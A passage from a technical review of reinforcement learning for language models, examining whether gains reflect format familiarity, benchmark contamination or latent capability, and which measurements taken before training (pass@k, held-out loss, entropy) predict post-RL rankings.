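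Without those labelled cases, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses and scored 25%. If a model's most common answer is the same for every patient, rewarding the majority answer only makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Familiarity or latent capability

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains from fine-tuning come from familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. But they prepare the models with reinforcement learning. If a base model catches up with its fine-tuned versions after a short course of similar training, the training may have taught it the format, or it may have brought out a latent capability, one that the weights support but ordinary answers rarely show.

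The second stage, which trains the model towards its most common answer, could easily raise accuracy without changing the format. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 13 of 32 well-formatted responses, and no wrong answer appears more than six times. The most common answer is correct, so training pushes the model's success rate on that question from 41% towards 100%. In Wang and Heckel's comparison on MATH500, this stage alone helped more than training on the single labelled example alone, and the two together did best.

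The two readings make different predictions about what happens when a researcher fixes only the format. If the problem is familiarity, a worked example in the prompt or a reward for format alone should recover nearly the whole gain. If the problem is unreliable reasoning, a large part should remain, especially on hard problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues tried both fixes on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
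|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| One worked example in the prompt | 59.0 | 34.7 | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Reward for format only | 65.0 | 45.9 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 73.6 | 50.6 | 32.4 | 17.1 |

The format reward recovered 77% of the gain on MATH500 and 79% on the AMC competition, but only 39% on Minerva and 15% on AIME, the hardest of the four. The AIME figure is imprecise because the test has just 30 problems. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% reached with reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH500, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, far short of the 61.4% reached with reinforcement learning.

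The timing of gains also helps distinguish learning the format from improving at the task, since a model can learn a format quickly. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a reward for format alone matched a reward for correct answers for the first 15 steps, then brought almost no further improvement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding a model's confidence in its answers generally worked better than rewarding the format, though neither reward used correct answers.

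Du and colleagues measured both effects in a single run. After 2,000 further steps, strict accuracy had risen from 5.0% to 40.8% and lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. If the model had only learned to wrap the answers it could already get right, strict accuracy would have risen to 30.0%, so format accounts for about 70% of the strict gain. The remaining 11 points are uncertain because the confidence intervals in their related tests imply only about 120 problems.

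Lenient grading seems to be the most direct way to tell whether a low score reflects an unfamiliar format or a lack of ability, but it can miss cases where the format stops a model from reaching an answer at all. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 36.0% on MATH500 with the standard grading program and 35.8% with a language model that looked for the right answer anywhere in the response, so there were almost no hidden correct answers to find. Yet training with the format reward raised the score to 65.0%, probably because the model had been repeating itself instead of finishing its solutions.

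A high pass@k before training doesn't show whether a base model's failures come from an unfamiliar format or from unreliable reasoning, because in either case the model can succeed in some of its attempts. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen base model got wrong in its single most likely response but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. This is evidence against the idea that training created new abilities, but the earlier failures could have had either cause.

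The evidence supports Wang and Heckel's reading for much of the gain on easier tests, but it points to a latent capability for much of the gain on harder ones. Their result shows that the base model could reach about the same level as most of its fine-tuned versions, but not that fine-tuning taught those versions only the format.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models doing mathematics. *Mirage or Method?* found that surprising results, such as learning from one example, depend on the base model already having a high pass@k on the task, so the method may reveal less when pass@k is low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 had already seen some of the test questions.

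A more decisive experiment would train the Qwen base models with only a format reward, then compare them with the fine-tuned versions under the same test conditions. If familiarity with the format explains the 27-point gap, the gap should nearly vanish again. If the majority stage brought out a latent capability, a gap should remain and be widest on the hardest problems. In that case, neither a better prompt nor a more forgiving grader would be enough to correct the early ranking.

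## Whether leaked test questions explain the differences between families

Leaked test questions might explain Qwen's large gains in mathematics more simply than reasoning habits or test formats do. Many benchmark questions are on the web with their solutions, so a model may read them during pretraining. Researchers call this contamination. If Qwen had seen the test questions and Llama had not, reinforcement learning might only be making Qwen better at recalling answers.

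### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The suspicion that test questions had leaked grew out of an odd result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual check that an answer is correct. In one version, a coin toss decided whether each answer earned a reward. In another, the model earned a reward only for matching a wrong answer taken from its own most common mistakes.

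The model scored 49.4 on MATH500 before reinforcement learning. Training with correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, compared with 24.1 for wrong rewards and 21.4 for random ones. Scores for Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or fell when the rewards were random or wrong.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to what they call code reasoning, in which a model writes Python code as part of its solution without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

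Two experiments support the idea that code explains Qwen's gains. Making Qwen begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training, while the same change lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2. The second experiment withheld the reward from any answer that contained code. Rewarding format alone then stopped helping Qwen, but rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

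Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of habits by random rewards to GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability. Random increases and decreases should cancel out, but once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, GRPO blocks further increases while still allowing decreases. A token that starts at 85% can't rise that far, because it would have to pass 100%. The limit therefore holds back rarer tokens and favours whatever the model already does most. In a February 2026 revision, they add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

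### Completing half a question

Training could amplify memorised answers as well as a habit of writing code. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a team mostly from Fudan University tested whether models had memorised questions by giving them only the first part of each one. A model that has never seen a question should rarely write the rest word for word. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly when given the first 60%.

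| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%.

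Some question endings are easy to guess when they are short. Given the first 80% of each question, even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025, which it can't have seen. Longer endings are harder to guess, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of MATH500 from the first 40% of each question, against 0.6% for Llama, so the text of many MATH500 questions was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

It is less clear whether Qwen had memorised the answers. Once it has reconstructed a question, it can recall the answer or work it out, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on common benchmark questions with changed numbers. Recall of the original answers can't explain that accuracy.

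The gains from faulty rewards roughly follow the pattern of leaks. Random and wrong rewards each added about 10 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 the gains from rewards other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. On tests this small, the difference is two or three problems.

### Arithmetic that no model had seen

The Fudan team argued that if Qwen's mathematical strength explained the gains, faulty rewards should also work on new problems. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes into random calculations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step calculations and once with ten-step ones.

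The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. The team used a graded reward instead:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 190 earns about 0.48.

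Qwen improved steadily only with correct rewards, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable. They brought small gains at five steps, which the team attributes to learning the format, but these faded at ten steps. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

The team concludes that contamination rather than mathematical strength explains the gains from faulty rewards on MATH500. The experiment shows that those gains don't carry over to every kind of mathematics, but long calculations differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model. For instance, they offer little choice of method, so training may have no better habit to amplify.

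Leaked answers also don't explain all of the MATH500 gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen base models scored much lower when questions were put in the official chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the level it had reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4%. Chandak and colleagues found that some trained models scored lower than their own base models did when the base models were tested properly.

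### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. During training with wrong rewards, the model became more confident in the correct MATH500 answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became less confident in the correct answers and also worse at predicting the text. These results are what one would expect if training had strengthened a direct link from question to answer in Qwen.

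The researchers traced the effect to the model's middle layers. They selected questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the selected MATH500 questions from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on similar questions from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

Selecting questions this way assumes part of what the study was meant to show, because a model can also start getting a question right by reasoning better or formatting its answer properly. The untrained model already scored 78% on the selected MATH500 questions, so many were probably borderline. Yan and colleagues also class Minerva as contaminated because its scores changed so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60%.

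A more selective test avoids some of these problems. The researchers trained a detector on the activity of layer 19 and weakened 50 neurons only when the detector flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the gain depends on recall. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because the model also stores answers elsewhere or it was not recalling them.

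Qwen3-8B was also able to complete leaked questions, so the problem didn't end with Qwen2.5.

### Random rewards without leaked questions

Later studies found that random rewards can help models other than Qwen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used them in *Exploration vs Exploitation* to train a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its MATH500 score rose from 66% to 74% on average over six runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64% to 70%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed.

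This is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH500. It is stronger evidence against GRPO's limit as the cause. In their runs, the limit affected at most 0.2% of the training signal for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model often improved more without the limit. They suggest that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

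In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic word problems so that the questions could not have leaked. They used correct or random rewards to train checkpoints from different stages of the pretraining of OLMo 2, a model with seven billion weights. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, while random rewards added only 4.3. After five billion tokens of mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

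The eight runs behind that average varied widely by chance. Four reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Random rewards added more than 10 points on average at only three of twelve mid-training checkpoints, and they lowered the score at some. Still, remembering particular questions can't explain a rise to 77.5% on new ones.

Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation. They trained the two checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so that neither had fewer wrong answers to reinforce. When both trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When both trained on the later checkpoint's answers, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. What a model has already learned therefore affects how it responds to the same training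 signal. Two other checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

*Mirage or Method?* found a similar exception for Llama. Faulty rewards improved its performance on two types of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code to solve them.

The results are consistent with each other if random rewards can strengthen any useful tendency a model already has. For Qwen on MATH500, those tendencies could include recalling answers, writing code and finishing in the right format. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, calls the cause unsettled because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on probability changes.

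### Two ways a leak can distort a ranking

A leak can affect the score before reinforcement learning or the gain from it. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. On questions that neither has seen, model C scores 45% before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards, while model L scores 40% and then 55%, so C is 5 points better both times. Now suppose 40 of the questions leaked into L's training data, and L gets all 40 right whenever it can recall them.

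| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Model L on unseen questions | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| Model L, recall works from the start | 64 | 73 | 9 |
| Model L, recall works only after training | 40 | 73 | 33 |

In the third row, L seems far ahead before training but seems to have little room to improve. A developer would choose it and end up with the weaker model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns of this case, in which a leak leaves reinforcement learning little room to show improvement.

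In the fourth row, the early scores rank the models correctly, but L overtakes C on the leaked test, so L seems to respond unusually well to training. Anyone checking the early test against this result would conclude that the early test had failed, when the later test is the misleading one. Leaked questions in the later test may explain some published rank reversals.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, deliberately produced the second kind of distortion. They continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming benchmark, near the beginning. The contaminated versions' scores jumped at first, but by the end of this pretraining they were about level with the clean versions' scores. After SFT or GRPO on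 clean data, the contaminated version was more than 2 points ahead in nearly every case, and the largest gap was about 4 points.

After SFT, the contaminated versions led only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, they also led, by less, on similar tests that had not leaked, so they had learned something generally useful from the leaked questions. The error bars don't cover variation between training runs, and the gaps are far smaller than Qwen's 21-point gain from random rewards. But real leaks can involve many more copies of each question. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark answers between 4 and 144 times and found that the effect grew with repetition and faded with later training.

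### What leaks leave unexplained

Contamination probably accounts for part of Qwen's gain on MATH500, AMC and AIME 2024, so comparisons of Qwen with Llama on these tests are unreliable. But contamination can't explain the whole difference between the families. On the Fudan team's new calculation problems, Qwen surpassed the best of its 16 earlier attempts after training with correct rewards, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not surpass its own best. Qwen also learned faster than Llama on Countdown, whose puzzles have no stored solutions to recall.

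Recall also doesn't explain the results on Minerva well. Its questions show almost no sign of having leaked, yet training with correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's performance on it far more than rewarding format alone did.

### Checks that separate recall from ability

No single check is enough, because each one misses some kinds of leak or confuses recall with something else.

- **Cut the questions short.** The evaluator gives the model the first 40% to 60% of each question and compares the result with a test written after the model's training. This finds exact copies but can miss reworded or translated ones.
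- **Use new questions.** These can come from a recent competition or a generator. They need to be about as hard as the old ones and require similar methods, or a drop in the score may only reflect a different task.
- **Change the numbers.** A model that has memorised an answer should fail when the correct answer changes. A model that has memorised the method may still succeed.
- **Find the best starting score.** The evaluator tests the base model with several prompts, with and without the chat template, and gives it the same answer length as the trained model.
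- **Train with random rewards as a control.** *Spurious Rewards* recommends this. If random rewards raise the score almost as much as correct ones, the gain says little about what the correct rewards taught. The results of Mao and colleagues suggest that the control needs several runs.
- **Check before and after reinforcement learning.** Before it, a leak may not affect the score yet. Afterwards, it may be harder to detect: Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that GRPO weakened the signals that detectors rely on while much of the inflated score remained.

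## Which measurements before reinforcement learning predict better

Even a clean test in a familiar format measures only how often a model succeeds now. Several other measurements taken before reinforcement learning better predict how models will rank afterward, at least under some conditions. They work best for comparing models that share most of their training, such as checkpoints of one run or differently fine-tuned versions of one model. There is less evidence that they work for base models with different pretraining data.

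### Pass@k and held-out loss after fine-tuning

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* is the largest test of alternatives to the ordinary score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT, then applied reinforcement learning and averaged each model's scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. The 43% figure given earlier for the post-SFT score comes from one of these comparisons, which used Llama3-8B-Instruct.

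The researchers tried two other predictors. They chose pass@64 because reinforcement learning mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones. The other was held-out loss, the model's prediction loss on reasoning examples that came from the same collection as the SFT data but were not used in training. This loss rises when a model starts to memorise its training examples.

They tested the predictors on two decisions developers face: how much SFT to do with one collection of examples, and which examples to use. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the post-RL score.

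| Decision and model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT, Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of SFT, Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Llama 8B | 0.69 | not usable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral 12B | 0.70 | not usable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because it would partly measure how closely the held-out examples resemble each model's training data.

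Kang and colleagues also tried to predict the final score itself, by fitting a straight line to half the models and applying it to the other half. Among Mistral models given different amounts of SFT, pass@1 explained 29% of the variation in final scores, pass@64 57% and held-out loss 79%. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 0.5" matches this rise from 0.29 to 0.79. The improvements in rank correlation in the table are smaller, between 0.12 and 0.28.

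Each row of the table uses only 10 to 17 of the hundreds of models the project trained, so a few models could change a correlation noticeably. The calculations also exclude Qwen3-4B. More SFT raised its early score substantially, but its final scores were mostly close together. The predictors are therefore untested on the family whose final scores responded least to differences in SFT. The study covers only mathematics and GRPO.

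Pass@64 takes a lot of compute for a test, since it needs at least 64 attempts at every problem, and the researchers made 256. But it takes little compared with the training it could save. One reinforcement learning run took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours, and they repeated the training at least four times for each recipe. They suggest first discarding models that have both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

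### Why extra fine-tuning can raise the early score and lower the final one

Training on the same examples for up to eight passes gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a visibly worse score after reinforcement learning. In another comparison, a Llama model trained on more varied examples without repetition scored 5% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on repeated examples before reinforcement learning, and about 6% higher afterward. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

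Short examples had a similar effect to excessive repetition. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its early score rises fast. After reinforcement learning, models trained only on short examples often scored lower than models trained on examples of varied length.

The likely reason is a loss of variety. Each extra pass makes the model more likely to repeat the solutions it was trained on, which can help when it has a single attempt. But if its answers to a problem are nearly all the same, GRPO has little to compare.

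Researchers measure this variety with entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it puts all the probability on one. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned checkpoint with an over-trained one. The over-trained checkpoint had lower entropy (0.024 versus 0.184). On MATH-500, it scored slightly higher on pass@1 (15.8 versus 15.2) but lower on pass@k, which allows several attempts (27.0 versus 30.5).

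Aphale and Liu (2026) followed the effect through reinforcement learning in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved checkpoints between 1 and 5.8 passes through the problems, and trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Passes over the SFT data | Entropy before RL | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
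|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the worst one for reinforcement learning.

Aphale and Liu explain the failure through the variance of the rewards within a group. If a model succeeds with probability p and writes g answers per problem, the expected variance is

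p(1 − p)(g − 1) / g

This shrinks towards zero as p does. With groups of eight, more than half the groups contain no successes once p falls below about 0.083, because (1 − 0.083)^8 is about 0.5. The most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint started above that level, at 0.187, but in one run its success rate had fallen to 0.020 by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups contain only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them.

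This account is a better explanation of the checkpoint's struggle to recover than of the initial fall, because a model that repeats itself can still be right as often as before.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The best scores during training come from only 40 test problems with 20 attempts at each. In a more thorough test with 128 attempts, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 0.597 for the checkpoint with the lightest fine-tuning and 0.553 for the one with the heaviest, which still finished last. That gap is much smaller than the one between their best scores during training. All five checkpoints had scored higher on the more thorough test before reinforcement learning.

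Extra SFT did no such damage to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 between 0.351 and 0.413. Four checkpoints with different amounts of SFT finished close together on pass@10, in the same order as before. Over-training seems most dangerous when a model's success rate is already low.

Pass@64 would have been little help in choosing among the Qwen checkpoints because it ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932. Rank correlation with the outcome was 0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for pass@1. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest pass@1 would therefore have worked slightly better than choosing the one with the highest entropy, but a developer could not have known that in advance. The prediction from entropy was also wrong for the checkpoint with 3.8 passes in one run, so Aphale and Liu recommend also watching how fast entropy falls early in reinforcement learning. The danger levels they give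 apply only to this model.

### When pass@k can rank checkpoints

Evidence from robotics suggests that pass@k works best as a tie-breaker. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) studied robot-control models that first learn to imitate human demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning or other training. To measure pass@k, the researchers started a simulated robot k times from the same position and recorded whether at least one attempt succeeded.

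As imitation training continued, pass@k at a large k peaked earlier than pass@1 and then declined. The robot became more reliable from positions it could already handle but lost its occasional successes from harder ones. Gains on the easy positions can hide these losses in the average success rate.

The researchers compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had a similar pass@1 but a higher pass@k. The earlier checkpoint did better after reinforcement learning and after fine-tuning on new tasks. They also retrained models on the successful attempts that each checkpoint had produced. The model trained on the earlier checkpoint's attempts succeeded 37.1% of the time on a threading task and 55.8% on a mug-clearing task, compared with 32.1% and 50.2% for the model trained on the final checkpoint's attempts.

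But pass@k did not rank all the checkpoints correctly. When a much earlier checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than a later one, which of the two did better after reinforcement learning depended on the task and the amount of training. On some tasks, an earlier checkpoint with a high pass@k eventually did better, but only with enough training, as would happen if the learning curves crossed.

Studies of language models can miss this weakness if their checkpoints improve in every respect at once. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, compared checkpoints from successive points in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell whether pass@k is itself a useful predictor or only reflects how good the model is overall.

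Repeated attempts on a real robot are slow and expensive, so Sun and colleagues also propose a test that uses recorded demonstrations. The model generates many possible actions for each recorded situation, and the evaluator measures how far each one is from the human's action. The smallest errors indicate whether the model can produce a good action, and the largest indicate how unreliable it is. The method scores each checkpoint on both measures, ranks the checkpoints by the worse of their two scores, and picks the top one. On the simulated threading task, it picked the same checkpoint as the repeated trials did.

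### Pretraining loss within one series of models

All these tests are run after some imitation training, but a developer choosing a base model needs a prediction before then. The strongest evidence that such an early prediction is possible comes from the chess models of Shen and colleagues, where the rank correlation between pretraining loss and the post-RL score reached 0.99 in magnitude.

The researchers summarised 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning in one formula:

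score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute for reinforcement learning. A base model's loss determines f, its score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Its size and amount of pretraining determine g, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. When the researchers fitted the formula to all runs but one, it predicted the remaining run well, provided they supplied that model's actual pretraining loss.

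The 0.99 figure relies on post-RL scores taken from a line fitted to each run, so the score is an extrapolation for any run that ended before the reference amount of compute. The relationship between pretraining and the rate of improvement did not hold on easy puzzles, where strong models were close to the maximum score.

The experiment was also unusually well controlled. All the models had the same design, SFT recipe and source of games, and their vocabulary had only 81 tokens.

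Loss can predict well within such a series and still fail across model families because it averages over all the text in a test set. Reinforcement learning depends more narrowly on the probability that the model gives to good complete answers, which *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls coverage. The paper proves that coverage determines whether post-training, or choosing the best of many attempts, can succeed, and that next-token prediction tends to improve coverage as a side effect.

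Within one series, more pretraining therefore both lowers the loss and improves coverage. Across families, a model with lower loss can have worse coverage. For example, a model trained mainly on news and fiction may predict general text better than one trained on mathematics, yet give less probability to correct solutions. Losses are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, although measuring in bits per byte removes that problem.

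Zeng and colleagues compared model variants that differed in training objective and data. Testing the variants with a few worked examples in the prompt predicted performance after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) better than ordinary loss did. An early test of answering from retrieved documents correctly predicted the better model after SFT in 70% to 77% of pairs, depending on the final task. The early test of answering from memory was right in only 47% of pairs when the final task was also answering from memory, so a test that resembles the final task isn't necessarily the best predictor of it.

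They then trained a classifier to combine five early measurements. It identified the better model in 73% to 75% of pairs, but training it required results from 30 other variants after fine-tuning. That might suit a laboratory that trains many small models, but it would be a lot of extra work to choose among a few large ones. All these results are for SFT without reinforcement learning.

### Recognising good answers before writing them

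A base model may be unable to write a well-organised answer to an open question but still assign a higher probability to a good answer than to a bad one. Li and colleagues built their predictor, RuDE, on this idea. It uses pairs of answers to prompts about medicine, law and finance, and to prompts that give complex instructions or ask for creative writing. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness or a required format.

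One language model wrote an answer that met every criterion and another of similar length that broke between one and five of them. A second language model checked both answers and sent them back for correction until they fitted. For each base model, the score is

S = share of pairs where log P(good answer | question) > log P(bad answer | question)

The researchers tested 16 base models with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters and compared the results with how well the makers' own instruction-tuned versions answered open questions in the same fields. The correlations were above 0.90, whereas multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the medical results.

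These correlations are high partly because the models differ widely in size. Large models tend to do better on both tests, so a correlation of 0.9 across this range doesn't mean the predictor can tell two similar candidates apart. The models' developers also used different post-training recipes.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 41.4% on pairs where the bad answer broke several criteria, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test gave two worked examples and then showed both answers as options A and B, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the format.

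Li and colleagues checked their test against reinforcement learning with only three models, training each for 200 steps on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics. The models finished in the order of their early scores, with Qwen2.5-14B (63.6) first, Qwen3-4B (53.9) second and Qwen2.5-7B (40.7) third. The test correctly placed a 4-billion-weight model above a 7-billion-weight one, which is encouraging. But a random ordering of three models is right one time in six, and the rewards resembled the test.

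*APTBench* (2025) applies a similar approach to agents, testing base models on steps from software repair and research tasks. Its scores followed the instruction-tuned versions' results on SWE-bench Verified much more closely than scores on MMLU, GSM8K or a programming test did. The relationship became stronger when researchers removed tasks with very long inputs. This evidence, too, comes from finished models trained with different recipes.

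### Predicting which problems will improve

An overall score can hide whether the changes from reinforcement learning are predictable. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, looked at individual problems instead. The study covers 18 post-training runs, eight starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Sixteen used reinforcement learning, and the other two trained the model to imitate another model that had already undergone reinforcement learning.

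Duan selected competition problems that the starting model solved occasionally, but in no more than about 10% of attempts. For each run, the gain on a problem is the increase in the model's success rate on that problem.

If an early measurement predicts these gains badly, it may be a weak predictor, or the gains may depend so much on chance that nothing could predict them. To tell these apart, Duan calculated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach:

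1. Split the runs from one starting model into two halves and average each problem's gain within each half.
2. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of averages. Repeat this for every possible split and take the mean, r.
3. Estimate the reliability of the average over all the runs, which is less noisy than the average over half of them, as R = 2r / (1 + r).
4. Take the square root of R.

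A predictor with a correlation of ρ captures ρ²/R of the explainable variation. For example, if r is 0.68, R is about 0.81 and the noise ceiling is 0.9. A predictor with a correlation of 0.45, half the ceiling, would capture only a quarter of the explainable variation.

The noise ceiling was about 0.9 for both starting models. Groups using different data and algorithms had largely improved on the same problems, so much of the variation in gains was predictable in principle. The starting model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 with the gains for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen one. A larger model's success rate on the same problems predicted the gains better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.45. The best single early measurement or combination accounted for only 30% of the explainable variation for DeepSeek and 24% for Qwen.

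Final accuracy was easier to predict than the gain, because a model's final accuracy on a problem partly reflects where it started. The same measurements captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the explainable variation in final accuracy. A measurement can therefore predict final accuracy well but still be a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

On 152 problems that both starting models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting model as well as the problem. Both models come from the Qwen2.5-Math line and have the same number of weights, so results from one model family may predict results in another even less well.

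The most useful predictor of a new run's gains was an existing run. The gains of a single checkpoint from another group correlated with the new run's gains at an average of 0.52 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Qwen. The best measurement on the starting model reached 0.36 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen, and the existing checkpoint predicted better in 17 of 18 cases.

Part of that advantage came from how the gains were calculated. Every gain was measured from the same estimate of the starting score, so an error in that estimate made separate runs look more alike. When Duan used independent estimates, the existing checkpoint's advantage shrank. Its correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, compared with 0.28 and 0.16 for the best early measurement.

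The noise ceiling also applies to the average over many runs. A single run's gains are harder to predict, because only 28% of their variation for DeepSeek and 36% for Qwen was shared with other runs.

A developer who has already trained a base model with reinforcement learning can use that run to plan the next one, but for a new base model there is no earlier run to use. Short trial runs are the nearest substitute, though they can mislead when the models' learning curves cross later in training.

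### Comparing the predictors

The correlations in the table come from different models and outcomes, so you can't use them to rank the predictors. The costs don't include the work of building each test.

| Measurement | Cost | Evidence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 after SFT | Low for one attempt per problem | Rank correlation 0.69–0.78 with post-RL scores (Kang and colleagues) | Too many passes over the SFT data; short examples; unfamiliar formats |
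| Pass@k at a large k | At least k attempts per problem | Rank correlation 0.92–0.98 at k = 64 (Kang and colleagues) | Barely separated over-trained checkpoints (Aphale and Liu); unreliable for robots when pass@1 differed (Sun and colleagues); lucky guesses |
| Held-out loss after SFT | Low; no answers to generate | Rank correlation 0.90–0.94 (Kang and colleagues) | Can't compare models trained on different SFT collections |
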